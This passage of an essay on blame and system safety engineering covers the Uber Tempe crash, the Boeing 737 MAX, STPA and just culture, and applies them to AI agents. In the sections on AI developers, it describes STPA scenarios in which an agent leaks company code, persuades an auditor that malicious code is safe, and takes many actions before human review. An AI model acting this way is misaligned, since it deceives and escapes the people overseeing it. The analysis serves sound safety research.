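Amazon also changed its own procedures by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, although The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. The same questions came up again in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links one of them to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed changes made with generative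 AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. This time, Amazon said that its systems had let a user's error spread. This explanation is more useful because it gives the company something to fix besides the user's behavior.

### Hindsight and local rationality

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome changes how people judge what came before it, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In one experiment, participants read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Participants who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%. Others were told that the British had won and estimated how likely this had been beforehand, giving an average of about 57%. People in Fischhoff's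 experiments were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

The engineer had to decide whether to trust the agent's answer without knowing, as Meta's spokesperson later did, that it was wrong. Hindsight can also mislead a company's critics. One of the Financial Times's sources called the AWS outages "entirely foreseeable", but said so after they had happened. An email from November warning about Kiro's permissions would be better evidence. An investigator at Meta could mix the wrong answer with 19 correct ones and ask engineers who had not heard about the incident which of the 20 they would check. If most of them would not check the wrong one, the first engineer's carelessness would explain very little.

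Safety researcher Sidney Dekker's local rationality principle advises investigators to assume that people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. Suppose 99 of every 100 answers from an AI agent are correct, and checking each one takes 15 minutes. An engineer would need 25 hours to check all 100 and find the one mistake. That may be worthwhile if the mistake would expose sensitive data, but an engineer who thinks a wrong answer will only waste an afternoon has little reason to do it. If that engineer skips the checks and a mistake does expose sensitive data, the investigator has to find out why the engineer did not know the stakes.

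Dekker contrasts two ways of using the term "human error". If investigators treat error as the cause of an accident, they can stop once they have identified the person who made it, and the remedy is to retrain, discipline or replace that person. If they treat it as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the organisation, they start from the error and ask what made the action seem reasonable and whether the next person in the job would do the same.

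Taken literally, the second approach has no natural stopping point. The manager who approved the agent's permissions also had goals, limited knowledge and a deadline, and so did the executive who set the deadline. Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause that they know how to fix. They have to stop somewhere, but "the engineer should have checked" is an early place to stop. With control-structure analysis, a method from system safety engineering, investigators can trace decisions like the manager's and the executive's more systematically.

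Local rationality explains an action without excusing it. Taking a serious risk with other people's lives to get home early may also make sense to the person who does it.

### The moral crumple zone

When an investigation stops too early, the nearest human operator can take the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in 2019 as a moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, though here the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and she acknowledged that it can happen unintentionally.

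Some experimental evidence suggests why people blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) studies who gets the blame when a person and an AI system work together and nobody can separate their contributions. It opens with the example of a bank where a loan officer and an AI model have rejected qualified applicants from a protected group. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with another human, even when they themselves were that person, according to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. People seem to regard an AI system as less able to make moral choices, so they hold the human responsible. The article also mentions research in which merely having a manual mode increased the blame people placed on the human when the AI made a mistake.

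The second result is a problem for anyone designing human oversight, because a stop button that lets an operator prevent harm may also attract blame to an operator who had no realistic chance to use it. The common management advice to give every AI agent a human "owner" carries the same risk. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that the owner may be an employee who signed off on a system they did not design and could not fully inspect. It also describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made.

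### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented test of Elish's idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed a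 one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set the car maker's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also said her long periods of looking away were a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that can follow when a system usually works.

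The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the accident by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and failing to guard against their complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also removed the second operator who used to ride in each test car. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

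In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the criminal case well, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person nearest the accident, although the NTSB had criticised Uber at length. The idea is less apt on the question of control, since Vasquez could have braked at any moment and did not need to understand the software to see a person in the road. Uber also faced consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family and lost permission to test in Arizona.

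"Operator error" is therefore a true description of the crash but a poor guide to preventing another, because it does not explain why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian or why Uber expected one person to watch a mostly successful system for hours. A more disciplined operator might have saved Herzberg, but so might a second operator, or a system that started braking a few seconds sooner, with no delay.

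### How many incidents begin with design?

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to shift attention from users to designers. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, they traced 83% of the workplace incidents they analysed to a mismatch between an AI system's traits and those that workers wanted. They used 12 pairs of opposing traits, such as "imaginative" and "practical". For example, lawyers wanted a practical research tool but got an imaginative one that made up court cases.

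The researchers started with 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and classified 286 as workplace incidents. Workers had rated the relevant tasks in only 214 of those, and the researchers found a harmful mismatch in 179. The paper's main figure is therefore 179/214, or about 84% (the paper gives it as 83%, 83.4% and 83.6% in different places). Across all 286 workplace incidents, the share would be between 63% and 88%, depending on how many of the other 72 involved a mismatch.

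GPT-5 classified the incidents from news reports. For each task, it judged whether the AI had shown a trait and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 incidents, and their agreed judgements closely matched the model's, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is good evidence that GPT-5 interpreted the reports much as the researchers did, but weaker evidence about what caused the incidents, because journalists often do not know how a system worked or what its users were thinking. Every report also described a bad outcome, so hindsight could have affected both the model's and the researchers' judgements.

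An incident counted if a mismatch on any one of the 12 pairs contributed to it. The most common mismatch, in about 59% of the tasks that had one, was an AI system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Few workers would ask for an imprecise system, so some of the 83% may show little more than that the AI performed badly. The study also has no comparison group of workplaces where nothing went wrong, and workers there may put up with basic, imprecise tools every day.

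De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although the counts they give, 293 of 378, come to 78%. More importantly, the 197 developers they surveyed had not built the systems in the incidents. The survey asked what traits developers would prefer for a task, and the researchers inferred from the answers what the systems' developers had deliberately designed. An investigation of a particular accident would need design documents or interviews to support that conclusion.

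The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. Amazon used an automated system to manage its Flex delivery drivers, and the system dismissed some of them after delays caused by traffic or weather. Human resources workers in the survey wanted such systems to explain their decisions and let people challenge them. In another incident, engineers could not switch off a bot that was making mistakes only a person could understand. Neither case makes sense as user error. But blaming "the developer" could end an investigation just as early as blaming the user, and the researchers point out that employers' demands for speed shape what developers build.

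### Who should answer for a mistake?

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that Wharton School researchers put the question to more than 1,000 of them. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the AI vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

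The survey measures leaders' opinions about accountability, not the causes of mistakes. Its respondents ranged from managers to founders, so it gives little evidence of how the employees in question would answer. But the split is a practical problem, because three people at one company could each believe that somebody else has the duty to check. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the research, told Bloomberg that senior executives most often answered that they had never thought about it. In the same survey, 48% of managers said they let AI do work but required a person to approve it first.

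Entrepreneur describes a case in which an employee at a large US retailer made a mistake in the instructions for an AI system that answered customers' emails. The system sent false notices of refunds and cancellations to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive whose company sells employee-monitoring software, and who therefore has an interest in drawing attention to employees' mistakes. The employee's mistake cannot explain why the notices reached so many people, because the retailer could have tested the instructions on 20 customers first, or set the system to stop after an unusual number of cancellations.

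Contracts and laws may settle some of these questions before companies do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A bill announced in the US Senate on 1 October 2026 would instead expose both the developers of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack other systems.

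### Recklessness and just culture

Individuals can still be at fault, as when some people knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. An organisation that blamed every such choice on its own failings would be unfair to colleagues who follow the rules and to the people who get hurt. Victims and their families may also reasonably want somebody to answer for what happened.

Accountability can deter people only from things they choose to do. The threat of punishment can discourage operators from using a phone if they expect to be caught, but it cannot stop them from pressing the wrong button by accident. Uber banned phone use in its moving test cars and had a camera that could have helped enforce the ban. Regular reviews of the recordings, with modest penalties for violations, would probably have deterred more phone use than the remote prospect of prosecution after a death.

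The effect of discipline also depends on how errors are spread among the staff. Suppose 200 engineers together receive 20 dangerously wrong answers from an AI agent each month. They catch half, so 10 cause incidents. One engineer receives an average share of the wrong answers but never checks them, and so causes one incident every 10 months. Replacing that engineer with a typical colleague would prevent one incident every 20 months. A second approval that caught half of the remaining mistakes would prevent about five every month. If the careless engineer handled most of the dangerous work, discipline would prevent many more incidents.

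Many airlines and hospitals try to distinguish culpable acts from ordinary mistakes through what they call a just culture. European aviation law defines this as a culture that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A common version, developed by the US engineer and lawyer David Marx, divides conduct into three types. At the hydrogen terminal, they might look like this:

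| Conduct | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An operator means to press "hold" but presses "continue" | Console the operator and improve the controls |
| At-risk behaviour | An operator skips the comparison with the gas detectors, believing that the risk is small | Coach the operator and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | An operator knows that gas is escaping but continues in order to finish early | Discipline |

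The response depends on the operator's conduct, not the outcome. An operator who recklessly continues a transfer deserves discipline even if the gas disperses harmlessly, while one who presses the wrong button by mistake does not, even if somebody dies. Judging the conduct helps counter hindsight bias, though an investigator who knows about the death may still find it easier to see recklessness. Punishing honest mistakes can also make people afraid to report them.

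James Reason also recommended the substitution test, in which investigators ask whether a similarly qualified person in the same situation would probably have done the same thing. When Anthropic tested people reviewing an AI agent's commands, the reviewers let most of the dangerous ones through. Most people would approve a dangerous command in those conditions, so disciplining a reviewer who did is unlikely to make the next one any better.

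The test works poorly when a dangerous habit has become normal. If every operator on the night shift watches videos, the one on duty during an accident will pass the test. The organisation still has to stop the habit across the whole shift.

Investigators can put the same questions to managers. Uber's managers chose to remove the second operator and seldom looked at the recordings. In a just culture, investigators would examine what those managers knew about the risk at the time. Dekker argues that who has the power to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where the line falls. At Meta, the people judging whether the engineer should have checked could include those who let the agent post without approval. An investigator from outside their part of the company would have less reason to end the inquiry with the engineer.

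## How does system safety engineering model human decisions?

After an accident, investigators usually look for a component or person that failed, and sometimes they find none. Suppose a supplier retrains the hydrogen terminal's prediction model to raise fewer false alarms, and the new version meets its specification. The same month, the terminal's manager moves the gas detector readings to a second screen. The operator's manual says to compare the prediction with the detectors only when the model's confidence is low. Gas escapes, but the model predicts no danger with high confidence, so the operator continues working without checking the detectors. The model, the screen and the operator all performed as specified, but nobody had checked whether the changes were safe together.

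System safety engineers treat an accident like this as a control problem and "not just a failure problem" (Thomas, 2024, *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*). Investigators then ask who was responsible for keeping the gas below its flammability limit, what that person could do about it, and what they could know.

### Cheese, complexity and drift

James Reason pictured an organisation's safety barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with their weaknesses as holes. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors and violations by frontline workers. Others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed design, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains. The picture helped draw attention away from individuals, and it became so popular that one safety expert saw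 six conference speakers in a row show it, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. The main criticism is that it still depicts an accident as a chain of events. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups it with a 1930s model based on falling dominoes. If the holes open and close at random, the picture also cannot explain why several open together, as they did at Chernobyl.

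The US sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are "normal", because they follow from the structure of the system. He was concerned with systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device can interact with the rest of the system. Critics object that Perrow gave no reliable way to measure either property, which makes it easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled once it has had an accident. His theory may also be too pessimistic. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes, which suggests that engineers can learn to prevent many of them.

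In 1997, Jens Rasmussen described how work can drift towards danger without anyone deciding to take a big risk. He imagined work taking place inside three boundaries, where crossing one means bankruptcy, crossing another means an unacceptable workload, and crossing the last means an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary. At the terminal, busy operators might skip the comparison with the gas detectors on calm days, and later on most days, because nothing bad has happened. The main weakness of this account is that nobody can see the accident boundary until someone crosses it, so an investigator can describe almost any accident as drift afterwards. The terminal could at least track how often operators make the comparison, which would show whether work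 is moving towards the boundary but not how close it is.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed these ideas into a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP is based on systems theory, whereas older methods are based on reliability theory (*STPA Primer*). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within its safety constraints, which are limits on how it may behave. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a system with controls goes outside those limits, somebody or something has lost control of it.

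A controller is a person, team or machine that keeps a process within its constraints. It sends control actions to the process, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using its beliefs about the process, called a process model. Controllers also control one another. A regulator sets limits for the company that runs the terminal, the company sets limits for the operator, and the operator controls the pumps.

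Engineers apply the theory through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by asking how each control action could become unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a death on the quay. They then list the hazards that would lead to those losses under worst-case conditions, such as hydrogen above its flammability limit near the ship. They restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as keeping hydrogen near the ship below the limit. They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, such as requiring everyone to leave the quay if the gas exceeds the limit.

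In the second stage, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers with their control actions and feedback. The terminal's AI system belongs on the feedback path, because it informs the operator. If the company let it pause transfers by itself, it would become a controller too.

In the third stage, analysts look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The following examples use the operator's power to pause a transfer.

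| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not pause while gas is escaping |
| Given wrongly | The operator pauses when closing the valves will trap liquid hydrogen in a pipe, where it warms and expands |
| Wrong time or order | The operator pauses after the gas has reached its flammability limit |
| Wrong duration | The operator ends the pause before the gas has dispersed |

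The second row shows that pausing can also be dangerous, even though it seems safe. A dangerous pause is an error of commission, which a list of required steps would not reveal.

In the last stage, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a correct action might have no effect. An operator might fail to pause because the detector readings are on another screen, because they wrongly believe the model takes the wind into account, or because the company penalises delays. The operator might also press "hold" without the signal reaching the pump. Each scenario leads to a different safety requirement, because moving the readings, for example, would not remove the penalties or fix the signal. A single human error probability would combine the first three explanations and leave out the signal failure.

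### What the person in control believes

A process model can be wrong even when the person using it is competent and attentive. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who raises an aircraft's nose while it is flying too slowly. The pilot believes that the engines are increasing thrust, or that the automatic throttle will "wake up" and do so. But the throttle is in a mode that may not respond, and the cockpit gives the pilot too little feedback to tell. Raising the nose would make sense if those beliefs were true.

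The original method does little to explain how people come to hold such beliefs. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, note that the method's model of a controller is generic, so an analyst could use the same diagram for a driver and a piece of software. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended the method to help analysts understand why unsafe behaviour may appear appropriate at the time. Their extension applies Dekker's local rationality principle before an accident instead of after one.

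The extension has three main questions, which Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, summarise along with prompts for answering them. At the hydrogen terminal, an analyst might use them like this:

| Question | What the analyst would look for at the terminal |
|---|---|
| How did the operator choose what to do? | Competing goals, such as safety and the schedule; whether the operator acted from habit, applied a rule or reasoned the problem through |
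| What did the operator believe about the system? | Whether gas was escaping, how the model would behave in a strong wind, and what colleagues were doing |
| How did the operator come to believe it? | Training, past experience, which readings stood out, and how much effort it took to find the others |

The second question covers several kinds of belief. An operator may be right about the state of the process (gas is escaping) but wrong about how the process behaves, because they expect the AI system to raise an alarm if the leak gets worse. More detector readings would not correct that mistake, because the operator needs to learn when the system does not raise an alarm.

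In an MIT master's thesis, France (2017) used the method to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. The comparison shows why it helps to model drivers' beliefs during design. Two systems might have equally good sensors, but drivers of one might wrongly expect the car to brake for a pedestrian.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of basing a safety assessment on wrong assumptions about what people will notice and do. The software involved was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, so the case is about assessing human behaviour, not machine learning.

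Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still indicated too steep an angle five seconds later.

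On 29 October 2018, a wrong sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of unintended MCAS activation. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. On this basis, it classified unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the design requirements are, much as controllability ratings do for cars.

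Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would, but it did not simulate the wrong sensor reading that could set MCAS off. On the real flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a possible stall. Alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The airline crews therefore had to recognise the stabiliser movement among several apparent problems that the simulator pilots did not face.

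Three crews faced the same kind of fault and responded differently. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain cut off the electric control of the stabiliser, switched it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew of the flight that crashed the next day reversed more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully reverse the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut off the electric control while the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the flight data suggest that the control was on again shortly before the crash. None of these responses, including the one that saved the aircraft, matched Boeing's assumptions.

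In STPA's terms, the wrong reading led to an unsafe control action by MCAS and also confused the feedback that the pilots needed to correct it. An analyst who estimated the MCAS failure and the pilots' response separately would get the risk wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots misjudge a simple stabiliser fault 1 time in 100, but 1 time in 4 when other alerts accompany it. Using the first figure for a sensor failure that triggers those alerts would understate the risk of pilot error by a factor of 25.

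The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault whenever they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also called for better tools to test such assumptions. Boeing had relied on FAA guidance and told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, so other designs might share the weakness.

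STPA might not have prevented the crashes. It requires analysts to consider the feedback pilots receive, which would have been a good opportunity to ask what else a failed sensor would do in the cockpit. But an analyst who thought only about the stabiliser could have filled in the STPA tables and made the same mistake.

### Who controls an AI developer's agents?

Researchers have recently applied STPA to companies that develop AI. Mylius analysed a hypothetical company whose staff use an AI agent for research without knowing whether they can trust it, and looked for ways the agent could leak the company's code. One control action in the analysis is for the safeguards team to shut the agent down.

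In one of the loss scenarios, the team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of competitive pressure to finish important research. Team members believe closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule research managers. An inspector would find a working shutdown procedure and people trained to use it, but Sterz and colleagues might still call the procedure a pseudo-option because the managers can ignore it.

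In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that malicious code is safe. Mylius traces this partly to the auditor's susceptibility to persuasion, but also to three decisions about the work: the agent can send the auditor persuasive text, the company does not rotate auditors, and nobody checks the auditors' judgments. The company can change those three decisions more easily than it can find an auditor who can't be persuaded.

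These findings are plausible, but they provide limited evidence that STPA works better than other methods. Mylius compared them with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but its writers had not intended that argument to be complete. Mylius also acknowledges that another systematic method might find the same causes.

Barrett and colleagues consider a simpler arrangement, in which people control a system that contains AI. They describe controllers who know they should switch the system off but are unwilling to, perhaps because a company depends on it for revenue, a public service can't run without it, or managers have staked their reputations on it. In another scenario, which is close to Rasmussen's drift, an organisation relaxes its safety rules after a period without accidents, even though it may just have been lucky.

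The detailed analysis leaves out the managers and regulators above the controller. This is a serious omission for these two scenarios, because an operator who fears the cost of a shutdown is often responding to someone higher up who could change the incentives.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) include those higher levels in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied a generic developer that uses an AI coding agent on its own software, and reconstructed its controls from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and California and EU law. They used STPA and a related method for checking early design concepts, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). They also used FRAM, which deals with variation in everyday work.

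For the STECA part, they combined the documents into one description of who controls what, then looked for gaps. They found four control actions with no named person or team responsible:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI system can access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work elsewhere, when confidence in it drops
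- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Developers may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Still, California law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders have good reason to ask who is responsible for them. The same problem affects everyday safeguards. For example, the documents describe tools that block unapproved commands but do not name anyone who updates the list of approved commands.

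The study also reports that a named official can expand a model's use, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but that no named official can reduce it. This may overstate the gap, because the study's own list of controls gives the executive in charge of safety the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A clearer gap is that the documents don't make anyone responsible for withdrawing a model already in use, which is the decision that matters most once something has gone wrong.

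The STPA part shows how people can lose control of an agent even if nobody makes a mistake. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, but the company takes so long to approve the decision that the agent has already done the damage. In another, a warning reaches the team too late. The developers' documents suggest that about 30 minutes pass between an agent's suspicious activity and human review. An agent that takes one action every 10 seconds would take 180 actions in that time. A rule that automatically pauses an agent until someone has reviewed the warning might prevent those actions, whereas training the reviewers to judge better would not.

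### Would companies use these methods?

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced the practitioners to STPA and to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an older method in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and score the risks. The practitioners thought both methods would add useful structure to work that was often improvised. Many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they stand to lose.

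Participants were less confident that their employers would adopt the methods. Companies judged product teams by what they launched, and the people who assessed a risk often had no power to act on their findings. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants also worried that control loops would sometimes misrepresent social relationships. For instance, an arrow that describes how a community loses trust in a public service is much harder to draw than one from a company to a user.

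The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and recorded first impressions. Only two participants were engineers, and nobody had time to discuss the loss scenarios in detail. The study is therefore better evidence about the obstacles inside companies at that time than about how well STPA works on AI.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than the participants feared. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to speed up the work. For less than $2, the model helped them list 1,159 hazards for a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They then reduced the list to 50.

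The analysis also exposed a weakness in their plan for human oversight. They had added a screen for monitoring the app but had not arranged for anyone to check it regularly or considered that an operator might start ignoring its notifications. Language models make it easy to produce a long list of hazards, but people still have to decide which ones matter. Carlucci and colleagues, who also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, warn that its suggestions can influence which scenarios analysts consider.

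### No probabilities, and no single answer

STPA does not produce probabilities. An analyst can show that the terminal's operator might miss a leak because the detector readings are on another screen, but not how often this will happen. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimates based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. That is reasonable for outsiders, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Since STPA links every unsafe action to the losses it could cause, the company can start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses, but this does not help it choose between two scenarios that could both kill people.

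The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are supposed to make analysts' judgements visible so that others can challenge them. Human reliability analysts also disagree, but readers can easily compare two different probabilities for the same action, whereas they may never notice an action that an STPA team left out.

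A company could roughly estimate how many unsafe control actions it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose one team finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's actions. If it also found half of all unsafe control actions, there are about 100 in total (60 × 50 / 30). Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious actions and miss the obscure ones.

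Treating people as controllers creates a different kind of limitation. Suppose one operator forgets to restart a ship's cooling pump and another refuses because a colleague is working inside it. The table of unsafe control actions would list both under "not given". The loss scenarios can distinguish the two cases, and France and Thomas give analysts prompts about goals. But analysts use those prompts to explain unsafe actions, so they learn about people's purposes mainly where those purposes seem to cause trouble.

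Phillips and colleagues encountered this problem in a busy Dutch port. When a container terminal closed unexpectedly, road signs directed truck drivers to a holding area, but many drove to the closed terminal anyway and blocked the road. Using STPA with France's extension, the researchers found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them, and designed 29 measures in response. They then tried a different psychological model, which puts more emphasis on people's goals. From it, they inferred that drivers might want to see for themselves whether the terminal was closed, or might doubt that the holding area was the quickest way in. On this view, the port should make waiting there the fastest way to deliver a container, and make sure drivers know it.

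This is a better idea than a larger road sign because it gives drivers their own reason to cooperate. But the researchers based their analysis on port documents and three interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They had not yet interviewed any drivers, though they planned to interview people who make decisions on the ground later.

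## How do people keep work safe when the system falls short?

Safety researchers would call the Dutch port's plan for its truck drivers "work as imagined", meaning how designers and managers think people carry out a task. What the drivers did instead is "work as done". At the port, this difference led to a blocked road, but such differences can also prevent harm. The manual at the hydrogen terminal might require the operator to watch the prediction and the gas detectors. An experienced operator may also listen to the pumps, phone the ship when a reading looks odd, and slow the transfer before they have to.

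Resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the early 2000s, studies how people and organisations make these adjustments. Erik Hollnagel, who also developed CREAM, calls a system resilient if it can keep operating as required in expected and unexpected conditions by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance. He says this takes four abilities: anticipating what might happen, monitoring what is happening, responding to it, and learning from experience.

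### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two definitions of safety. Under Safety-I, work is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the causes of accidents, and managers remove those causes or add barriers. People appear mainly as a hazard, because they vary more than machines do. Under Safety-II, work is safe when as many things as possible go right. Analysts study ordinary work, and people appear as a resource, because they can adjust to conditions nobody planned for. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I analyst studies the failure, while a Safety-II analyst also studies the 9,999 successes.

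The case for Safety-II starts from the limits of procedures. Some publicly funded health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, and Hollnagel and colleagues point out that staff who tried to follow all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt. So people take shortcuts, change the order of tasks and improvise. These adjustments usually make the work succeed, but the same adjustment can occasionally make it fail. Suppose the terminal's operator often puts off a detector check to answer the ship's radio. One day the call is a warning about a leak, and answering it quickly prevents a fire. On another day the postponed check would have found the leak.

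Hollnagel and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of hospital tubes that carry medicine, oxygen or liquid food. If each kind has a different connector, a tired nurse cannot attach the wrong one. The constraint removes one dangerous kind of variation and leaves the nurse free to adapt everything else. A rule that forbade the nurse to depart from a fifty-page guideline would take away that freedom.

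In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues describe the practical choice as between centralised control and guided adaptability. Most workplaces need some of each, and Hollnagel and colleagues themselves recommend combining Safety-I and Safety-II.

### What crews do on normal flights

Airlines have some of the best records of how work is actually done, because trained observers sometimes ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. They note threats, crew errors, and how the crew handles both. In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published a report that drew on observations of 9,155 flights worldwide. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a study for NASA, added interviews with pilots and described an analysis of flight tracks.

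| Finding | Counted out of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% finished as originally planned | Observed flights (FAA) | Whether the changes made the flight safer |
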